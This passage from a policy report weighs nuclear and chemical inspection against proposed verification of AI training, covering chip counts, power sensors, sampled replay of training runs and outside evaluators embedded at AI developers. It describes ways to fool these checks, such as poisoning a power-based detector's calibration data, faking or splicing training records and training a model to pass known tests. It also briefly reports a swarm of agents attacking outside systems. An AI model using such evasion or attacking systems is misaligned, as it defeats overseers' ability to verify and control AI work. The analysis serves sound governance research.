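Urenco, a company that grew out of a British, Dutch and German partnership, is the best case for judging technical progress. Its plants came under the new inspections in the 1980s. It later introduced more productive centrifuges, expanded its European plants and opened one in New Mexico in 2010. France replaced its old gaseous diffusion plant with centrifuges based on Urenco's technology, and the United States closed the last of its own diffusion plants in 2013. Gaseous diffusion uses dozens of times as much electricity as centrifuges.

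Inspection did not prevent Urenco from improving its machines or winning customers, though it might have slowed the company a little. Russia offers a rough comparison, because international inspectors have had very little access to its enrichment plants. It too developed several generations of centrifuge, and it built the world's largest enrichment capacity. Both advanced, so inspection was evidently not decisive. But they differed in their designs, funding and markets, and two examples are too few to reveal a small effect.

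An industry employee, not an inspector, committed the best-known theft of centrifuge designs. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated technical documents and gained access to designs and suppliers' names. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and helped build its enrichment programme, which produced material for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

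In the late 1980s German engineers with experience of Urenco's technology sold designs to Iraq. They and Khan could study documents for months or years, ask colleagues questions and learn which suppliers made the difficult parts. An IAEA inspector on a short, escorted walk through a hall has none of these advantages. OTA had expected spying on chemical plants to work the same way.

There is no publicly confirmed case of an IAEA inspector passing on a company's centrifuge design. This is slightly stronger evidence than the similar record in chemicals, because investigators can sometimes recognise a stolen centrifuge design, whereas a stolen chemical process may leave nothing to trace. When inspectors examined the programmes in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004, they found machines based on Urenco's designs, which investigators traced to Khan. But investigators can trace only the programmes they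 discover, and a company could use a technique it learned from an inspector without their noticing.

In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The agencies wanted military secrets rather than commercial ones, and those inspections were far more intrusive than routine visits to an enrichment plant. The episode shows that a government can exploit an inspection body, though ordinary companies are unlikely targets.

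### What the two cases add to the chemical record

Most of the evidence from the chemical industry comes from rare inspections of plants with modest secrets. Experience at uranium enrichment plants suggests that frequent inspections can coexist with technical progress even when a secret is extremely valuable. This worked because inspectors could look for misuse by checking the pipes and traces of uranium, without opening the machines. In the negotiations over biological weapons inspections, evidence of a violation was hard to separate from companies' secrets. Companies therefore had better reasons to worry, and each new protection for their secrets made it easier to argue that the visits would achieve nothing.

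Neither case can prove how inspection affects innovation in general. The enrichment industry has only a few companies, and governments own or closely supervise most of them. They had to accept inspectors to stay in business, and their customers had few alternatives. A start-up with many competitors might react differently. Urenco succeeded under inspection, but nobody can know whether it would have developed its centrifuges faster without inspectors. The biological protocol never took effect, so it offers evidence of what companies feared, not of how visits would have affected them.

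## What inspectors would see at AI developers and data centres

No treaty sends international inspectors into AI companies. Researchers have drafted detailed rules for such inspections, but governments are still discussing much smaller steps. In September 2026, the United States and China were considering a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

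Inspectors would visit two kinds of company. Compute providers own or rent out the data centres and chips on which AI models run. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic design and train the models, often on rented chips. In a training run, thousands of chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

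### Three proposals for inspecting AI

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Inspectors would supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

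*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The paper does not propose a particular ban, and its methods could check many rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that tests of a model are genuine.

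The table measures chips in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, alongside a new international body | A government or a third party | International inspectors |
| What triggers a check | Continuous checks at data centres, every run above 10²², and credible evidence of a violation | Regular checks at an agreed frequency | A first count of chips, then monitoring |
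| What compute providers declare | Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with locations and serial numbers | Ownership and use of clusters with thousands of chips | Their chips and a register of the work the chips do |
| What developers declare | All training code and data, before a supervised run starts | Weights, data and code, through technology that hides them from inspectors | Work for inspectors to re-run, and models for testing |
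| What inspectors may examine | Chips, power and network readings, code, data, trained models and staff | Sensor readings, test results and staff | Chips, activity records and test results |

These proposals are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher helped write two of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the measures in eight proposed agreements. The newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), was published on 24 November and draws on past cooperation to explore how far the United States and China could check each other's AI work.

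Under the draft treaty, compute providers would be inspected continuously. They would have to update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Military and other sensitive sites could negotiate less physical access for foreigners.

Developers would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site before starting any run above 10²². The draft sets no deadline for an answer, so a slow or hostile inspector could delay a product without finding anything wrong.

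The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, modelled on those of the CWC. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours but could receive no more than 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own companies.

Most of the draft's effect on innovation would come from its bans on training and research, which would slow AI development even if inspectors learned no secrets. Imagining the same visits under a milder rule, such as a duty to test new models, helps isolate the effect of inspection itself.

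### What a data centre would reveal

Counting chips reveals the least about a company. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that no chips leave. They could also check the building against its plans during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. The compute provider would reveal how many chips it has, how it connects them and how the building is laid out. A rival could use this to estimate the provider's costs and spare capacity.

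The state worries instead that a list of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

Inspectors could do some of this work by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers remote data-centre tours directed by an auditor, but still rates them "relatively invasive".

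Checking the chips would put the chip maker's secrets at risk. A chip might contain a hidden feature that helps its owner deceive inspectors. To rule this out, inspectors could ask for the design and compare it with a few chips that a laboratory takes apart layer by layer. The design of an Nvidia chip belongs to Nvidia, even if inspectors are checking the conduct of an Nvidia customer. The draft treaty would also put chip factories under monitoring, especially those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

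Inspectors can learn more about what the chips are doing from power readings, because a chip draws current in one pattern when it trains a model and in another when it answers users' questions. The readings would therefore show when a cloud customer was training a model and for how long, which might help a rival guess when a new model was coming.

A recent prototype suggests that inspectors could detect AI training without seeing the model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was answering questions or sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test,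 it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips, or keep asking for explanations that expose more of the customer's work. The test also used a tiny model on a single chip, so it is weak evidence about a large data centre.

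Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. Inspectors set the alarm level using separate recordings of permitted work, which totalled about 28 minutes in this test. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the detector miss training that ran alongside normal work. It still flagged training that ran openly, so inspectors who tested it on an obvious case would think it was working. To prevent this, inspectors would need to control the chip closely while making the recordings, which means more access at the start in return for less later.

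Network records can expose much more, depending on whether inspectors measure the traffic or read it. Training normally requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. A provider could give 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would then need to check only the cables and switches, without seeing any code. The drawback is that the provider could not quickly switch those chips to training when customers wanted it.

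Devices that copy the traffic could pick up customers' questions, the model's answers or parts of the weights. A hospital that rents AI services might therefore have its patients' data copied during an inspection aimed at somebody else. Devices that record traffic between chips also need unencrypted data or the key to it, and sharing keys makes theft by outsiders easier. Baker and colleagues propose recording only a random sample of traffic and analysing it on secured chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, instead of individual chips or servers.

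### What a developer would reveal

The logs of a training run record its settings, its data and how well the model did at each stage, and can also show what went wrong. A rival who read them could avoid months of failed experiments. This confidential information belongs to the developer, which may be a customer of another company's data centre.

Training code is more sensitive still, because it contains the methods themselves. Under the draft treaty, supervised runs could use only techniques on an approved list. A developer with a new technique would have to explain it to foreign officials before using it on a large scale. Officials able to judge whether the technique is new could probably also see why it is valuable.

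The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the training site. That protects the weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a training method may be simple enough for an inspector to remember. Training data is another problem because some of it belongs to other people. The draft mentions health records, bank data and trade secrets, and requires supervised access and a log of who looked at what.

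Inspectors can test a model without seeing its weights by asking it questions and recording the answers. The developer still risks revealing an unreleased product's abilities. The inspectors must also keep their questions secret, since a developer that knows them in advance can train the model to pass.

Under the draft treaty, the new international body could demand copies of a model during a supervised run, including the finished version. Another article requires that body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, so each government could obtain models from the other country's companies. The draft also requires precautions for commercial secrets and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written. A developer would have good reason to object to the draft as it stands.

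Interviews are the hardest step to limit because a researcher may know everything described above. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and each researcher's own government could attend. Officials would also track where these researchers worked, which affects their privacy as well as the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviewers to a narrow, agreed set of questions.

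The draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) classes OpenAI and Anthropic as "high-risk organizations" because of their expertise and resources. An auditor working among a developer's staff would have far more time to learn its methods than the Monsanto engineer, who picked up valuable process secrets in two and a half days.

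### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Inspectors could check a training run without reading its code or data. The following hypothetical example combines the draft treaty's limits with methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

A developer plans to train a model on 1,000 H100 chips for 20 days (1,728,000 seconds), at half their top speed of 989 trillion calculations a second:

1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5 × 1,728,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10²³ calculations

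That is below the ban at 10²⁴ but needs supervision. Before the run, the developer commits to its code and data by giving the inspectors a hash of each. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work out the file from its hash. The inspectors supply random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it much harder to fake a run in advance.

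During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model's weights every 29 minutes, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. It sends the inspectors a hash of each snapshot, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the developer from changing its records unnoticed.

After the run, the inspectors choose 30 segments at random. The developer brings the snapshots, code and data for those segments to a sealed facility. Computers there check the hashes, repeat each 29-minute segment from its opening snapshot, and compare the result with the closing snapshot. The two will rarely match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences, so both sides must agree beforehand on how much difference to allow. Repeating 3% of the run would take 100 similar chips about six days.

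Suppose the developer had faked 100 of the 1,000 segments and used the chips for something else. Inspectors who repeated 30 segments would have about a 4% chance of missing all the fakes. If the developer had faked only ten segments, that chance would be about 74%, and inspectors would need to repeat around 260 segments to bring it down to 5%.

Sampling is even less likely to catch a developer that joins the records of two different runs, since only the segment at the join would look wrong. Quick tests on every snapshot, such as checks for sudden jumps in the weights, can help. Inspectors must also check that the code actually trains a model, because a developer could hide finished weights in the data and write code that copies them out.

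The inspectors then check whether the chips did anything else. Over a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 30,000 chip-days. The declared run accounts for 20,000 of them. Suppose answering customers' questions accounts for another 9,000, and the developer says the chips were idle for the rest. Power sensors would have to confirm that they were idle. At the speed in this example, a secret run above the 10²² limit would need only about 234 chip-days. To rule one out, the inspectors' accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.8% of the total, which is very demanding. Baker and colleagues warn that external sensors leave a margin of error and suit rules aimed at much larger violations.

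Finally, software in the sealed facility checks the code for banned methods and runs the agreed tests on the model. If everything passes, the inspectors receive a "yes". A "no" could result from a faulty chip or a badly chosen tolerance as well as from cheating. The inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then examine the doubtful segments more closely, and only later demand that the developer pause its chips.

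### Whether a sealed facility would keep the secrets in

The inspectors would supply and run the computers, so that the developer could not rig the results. People the developer trusts would control the surrounding room, block radio signals, watch the operators and search them on the way out, so that only the verdict could leave. A large amount of information could still enter.

The choice of chips would still cause disputes. Chinese inspectors might not trust the reports from American chips, but converting code to run on Chinese chips would create extra work for the developer and make comparisons less exact.

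A thousand yes-or-no answers contain about as much information as one sentence of text, far too little to copy a model's weights. But a single answer can be valuable to a rival if it reveals whether the developer uses a particular technique. The developer would therefore want to approve the questions, while the inspectors would want to keep some of them secret. Limiting what the test software may examine would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

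Fixed software also handles the unexpected poorly. Human reviewers could follow up a strange result, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer reviewers as an extreme solution. AI reviewers could also follow up strange results, and inspectors could then erase the AI's memory. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI would be good enough for this. AI has become much more capable since then, but an AI reviewer must also resist deception by a company that may understand AI better than the inspectors do.

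Outside the sealed facility, inspectors would rely on equipment that reveals tampering. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. Similar seals on sensors and server cabinets would show whether someone had opened them. Some designs also destroy the chip when they detect tampering, so a false alarm could be expensive.

### Which protections exist now

| Protection | State of development | Main weakness |
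|---|---|---|
| Seals, cameras and chip counts | Usable now | Cannot show what the chips are computing |
| Hashes of training records | Usable now | Show that a record is unchanged, not that it is true |
| Secure enclaves | On sale | A determined government could probably break them |
| Repeating sampled training | Small experiments | Needs a facility both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Prototype on one chip | Untested on a large cluster |
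| Recording traffic between chips | Needs development | The fullest versions require new hardware |
| Mathematical proofs of training | Research systems | Too costly for routine training of large models |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved software and hides its data even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But in 2024, Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Replacing four million insecure H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

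Several prototypes use enclaves to check only part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE, in which a developer sends hashes of intermediate training results to its client. The client later chooses a portion of the training for an enclave to repeat. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the enclave secretly picks training steps, repeats them during the run, and stops the run if the results differ too much. It can check only a few steps because an enclave is much slower than the chips that do the training.

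These systems were not built to withstand a hostile government, and some handle only simple models. The software in *AIBoMGen* (2026) automatically hashes and signs training records, but so far it works only for basic tasks with tables and images. According to *OVIG* (2026), training that engineers have optimised for speed is hard to repeat exactly, and enclaves offer incomplete protection.

Secure features built into new chips will take longer. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for features that could withstand most cheating by governments. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. Fitting the features to existing chips might take another year or two.

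Physical inspection needs none of this technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable". Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. But an agreement signed soon would probably expose more company secrets than the same agreement signed in five years, because inspectors can already be sent into buildings, while the methods that would hide secrets from them will come later.

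Companies could avoid that exposure under the draft treaty, but few would want to, because the owner of a cluster of chips must switch it off if inspectors cannot confirm what it is doing.

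## What AI companies have experienced and asked for

No treaty inspector has entered an AI company, but outsiders have begun to see much of what happens inside the largest American ones. Government institutes test models before release, nonprofit evaluators work in developers' offices, and the European Union can demand access by law. Most of this access has been voluntary, and most of the outsiders came from the company's own country or a close ally. It is therefore better evidence of how much of a burden access is than of how companies would treat inspectors from a rival state.

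### What government testers have seen

In 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced AI. The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes later tests in which the company gave British testers deeper access, including prototype safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers looked for ways to misuse the models for biological weapons and sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The US agency, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take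 control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI therefore got free security work from its outside testers. Chemical companies get nothing similar from OPCW inspectors, who mostly leave them with corrections to make to their declarations. The free work gives AI developers a commercial reason to welcome some testers, but not those working for a government that might prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it.

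Outside testers have sometimes had less than a week before a release and sometimes more than 20 working days. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Outsiders can test an early version while the company is still preparing the product, so this testing need not delay the release. But the American and British institutes test under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release, so their work is weak evidence about delays under a treaty whose inspectors could withhold approval.

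Testers can do most of this work without copying the weights or reading the training code. The main commercial secret at risk is what an unreleased model can do, which usually becomes public when the model launches.

### How companies reacted to Europe's legal powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer to compulsory foreign inspection, at least for American developers. It lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose AI model and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how much compulsory access burdens developers.

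In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI Act. Developers of the riskiest models who sign its safety chapter agree to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, though Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

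Neither response shows what companies think of inspection alone, since the code also covers copyright and paperwork. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that outside evaluation was not the part it disliked most. Walker's warning is closer to what Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical told senators in 1997, but Google signed anyway. It had a large European business to protect, much as the big chemical companies had exports.

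### What evaluators have seen inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to examine models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before customers get it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before a final test could have caught it.

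AI companies had already been giving outside reviewers more access. METR (2025), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and see unpublished evidence for a later report, though each company could decide which of that evidence METR published.

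In August 2026 evaluators began working inside AI companies, starting with METR at Anthropic. The table compares three arrangements, using details from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

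| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Four months, announced in November 2026 |
| Purpose | Measure how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Judge OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls |
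| Access | Internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of past runs | Training, tests and internal use of models, within agreed limits |

METR's assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 140 working days. That is more than seven times the roughly 18 inspector-days the OPCW spends on a Schedule 2 inspection, and it covered one question at one company. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. The burden on Anthropic was mainly the time its researchers spent explaining its data, for which there is no published figure.

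The evaluators learned things that outsiders could not have worked out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

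Readers have to take much of this on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

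This arrangement protects secrets from rivals while letting a few outsiders see them, as the OPCW does with confidential reports. It works only if the public trusts the evaluators and the evaluators can ask for what they need. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### Where OpenAI drew the line

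OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot that followed as much more restrictive. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

The terms show what OpenAI wanted to protect. Each Transluce employee who works at OpenAI needs the company's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce's staff may read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI normally hides this from customers, partly because rivals could use it to train their own models. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets from its report, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

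In return, Transluce kept the right to report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. A company that hides something from evaluators therefore draws suspicion, and British officials give chemical companies a similar warning about covering up equipment.

Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed their four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limited visits planned under the biological weapons protocol could also have left inspectors unable to reach a conclusion.

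### Whether the evaluators have leaked anything

There seems to be no publicly known case of an evaluator passing a developer's trade secrets to a rival. This is much weaker evidence than the OPCW's record, because evaluators have had deep access to only a few companies, for months rather than decades. A leak could also go unnoticed for months, because a rival that learned a training method in October might not release a model using it until the following year.

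Evaluators also give thieves a new target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

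A nonprofit that works for several developers could become more attractive to a spy than any one of them, because it holds secrets from all of them. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the material in their own buildings. OpenAI provides Transluce with devices to use on site, and Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These measures protect files, but an evaluator could still take ideas to another employer, as a former OPCW inspector could. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods, which would address this problem if they last long enough for the ideas to go out of date.

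### What developers have asked governments to require

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed request for compulsory access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators and called on governments to make its main competitors do the same. He compared the evaluators to the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products.

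*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined an American law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and wider powers to control the pace of development. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

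The first three parts are forms of inspection, and the other two are limits on development. A company could support either group without the other. In November, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so the delay does not show how much of a burden evaluators are. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). However, supporting a slower pace does not commit them to supporting a law that puts evaluators in their offices.

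OpenAI was earlier more cautious about compulsion. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government work with AI companies through a voluntary partnership and shield them from state laws. It later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic had. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI's pilot plausibly met that pledge but fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI still decides who comes in and what they see, which matters a great deal to a company preparing a new model.

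SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The opponents had many other complaints, particularly about liability, so their opposition does not prove that they objected to auditors. Google and Meta later voluntarily let METR examine internal models, which suggests that a company may accept evaluators and still resist a law requiring them.

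The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision in July 2026 that would require independent evaluations of the most capable AI models for catastrophic risks, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The state's House passed its version of the bill without the provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

All these proposals concern American evaluators or auditors whom an American authority would accept. Amodei treats agreement with China as a separate and harder step. He wants the United States to seek international coordination on safety while keeping its chip export controls. A developer that lets METR work in its offices has good reason to refuse a Chinese official the same access, because METR does not build competing models and China's government wants its own companies to catch up.

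### Whether Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means companies shaping regulation to serve themselves instead of the public, often by burdening smaller competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. He has his own interests in the argument, as a technology investor who had campaigned to stop states from regulating AI.

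Anthropic has something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company equally may preserve the leader's advantage. Evaluators could also reassure investors and customers, with little added burden for a company that already has evaluators.

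But these advantages come mostly from the limits on development. Inspection alone would not stop a competitor from catching up, and it would expose Anthropic's secrets as well as everyone else's. If anything, the leader has more to lose from a leak, because its rivals can learn more from its methods than it can from theirs.

Other parts of the plan are also hard to explain as self-interest. In September, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) suggested that voluntary evaluators might keep legislators away. Two months later, Amodei asked for legislation. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws and that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

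Whether the plan would hurt small developers depends on which companies it covers. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, an assessment as large as METR's would cost about $160,000. That is 0.16% of the cost of a $100 million training run, but more than 3% of the funds of a start-up that has raised $5 million. The developer's staff time would add to both figures. A law that applied only to the most expensive models would exempt the start-up.

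Start-ups may object even to a law that mostly exempts them. About 140 signed a letter organised by the investment firm Y Combinator against SB 1047, although the bill's main duties applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Some start-ups build products on larger companies' models and could have been harmed indirectly if those companies had released less. Others may have feared that the threshold would fall, as Johnson feared that the OPCW's limit of 20 inspections would rise. The letter is good evidence that small companies disliked the bill, but it does not show how they would view a requirement for evaluators alone.

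### Why Nvidia objects to location checks

Chip makers face a different demand from governments, which want to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that American senators introduced in 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to verify the chips' location, to catch smuggling to China. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a known server. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check doesn't show the chip's exact position or what its owner is computing.

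Nvidia opposed building government controls into its chips. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that secret access or a remote off switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. This is a serious objection to an off switch, but a much weaker one to a timed message. In December 2025, Nvidia itself announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location.

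Nvidia also had a large commercial reason to object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Even a harmless location check could cost Nvidia sales if Chinese officials told companies to buy from Huawei instead.

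According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay backs the Chip Security bill. Anthropic can easily support the bill's checks because it buys chips and would bear little of the burden, and because stricter export controls would slow its Chinese competitors. Amodei may still be right that smuggling is dangerous, but Anthropic's support is not evidence that the checks would cost Nvidia little.

### What compute providers could lose

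A compute provider's customers expect it to keep their work private, so it could lose business if inspectors saw that work. Private auditors already check large data centres' locks, access records and security procedures regularly, and big customers often insist on these audits. They show that outsiders can inspect a data centre without exposing customers' files. However, the auditors work under contract, and the provider can choose another firm the next year.

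The largest providers of rented chips also have a stake in AI models. Google develops its own, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. When such a company comments on inspection, it may be protecting its models or investments as much as its data centres. A provider that only rents out chips might readily accept cameras and chip counts but oppose any device that reads its customers' traffic.

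In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained very powerful models. The companies would have collected this information themselves, without on-site inspections. The rule would still have given foreign customers a reason to choose a provider from another country. An international treaty that bound every provider would remove that reason.

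### How Chinese developers deal with their own inspectors

China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require companies to cooperate with government inspections and to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

These checks have delayed products. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a team from the internet regulator had carried out its audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time and wasn't told clearly why, and the process took months. This is one anonymous account and may not be typical. Much of the delay came from censorship, since officials were testing whether the model gave politically acceptable answers. An inspection that only counted chips would leave far less room for dispute.

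Chinese companies kept releasing strong models under this system, so compulsory inspection has evidently not stopped them, but this doesn't show how many products they delayed or dropped. Their acceptance of their own regulator also doesn't suggest that they would accept American inspectors. The H20 dispute showed how suspicious Chinese officials are of American checks on chips inside China.

Chinese officials have supported international cooperation on AI in general terms, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for it. Under the planned hotline between China and the United States for AI incidents, each government would decide what to tell the other, and neither would have to let anyone into a data centre.

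## Which findings carry over from chemical plants to AI

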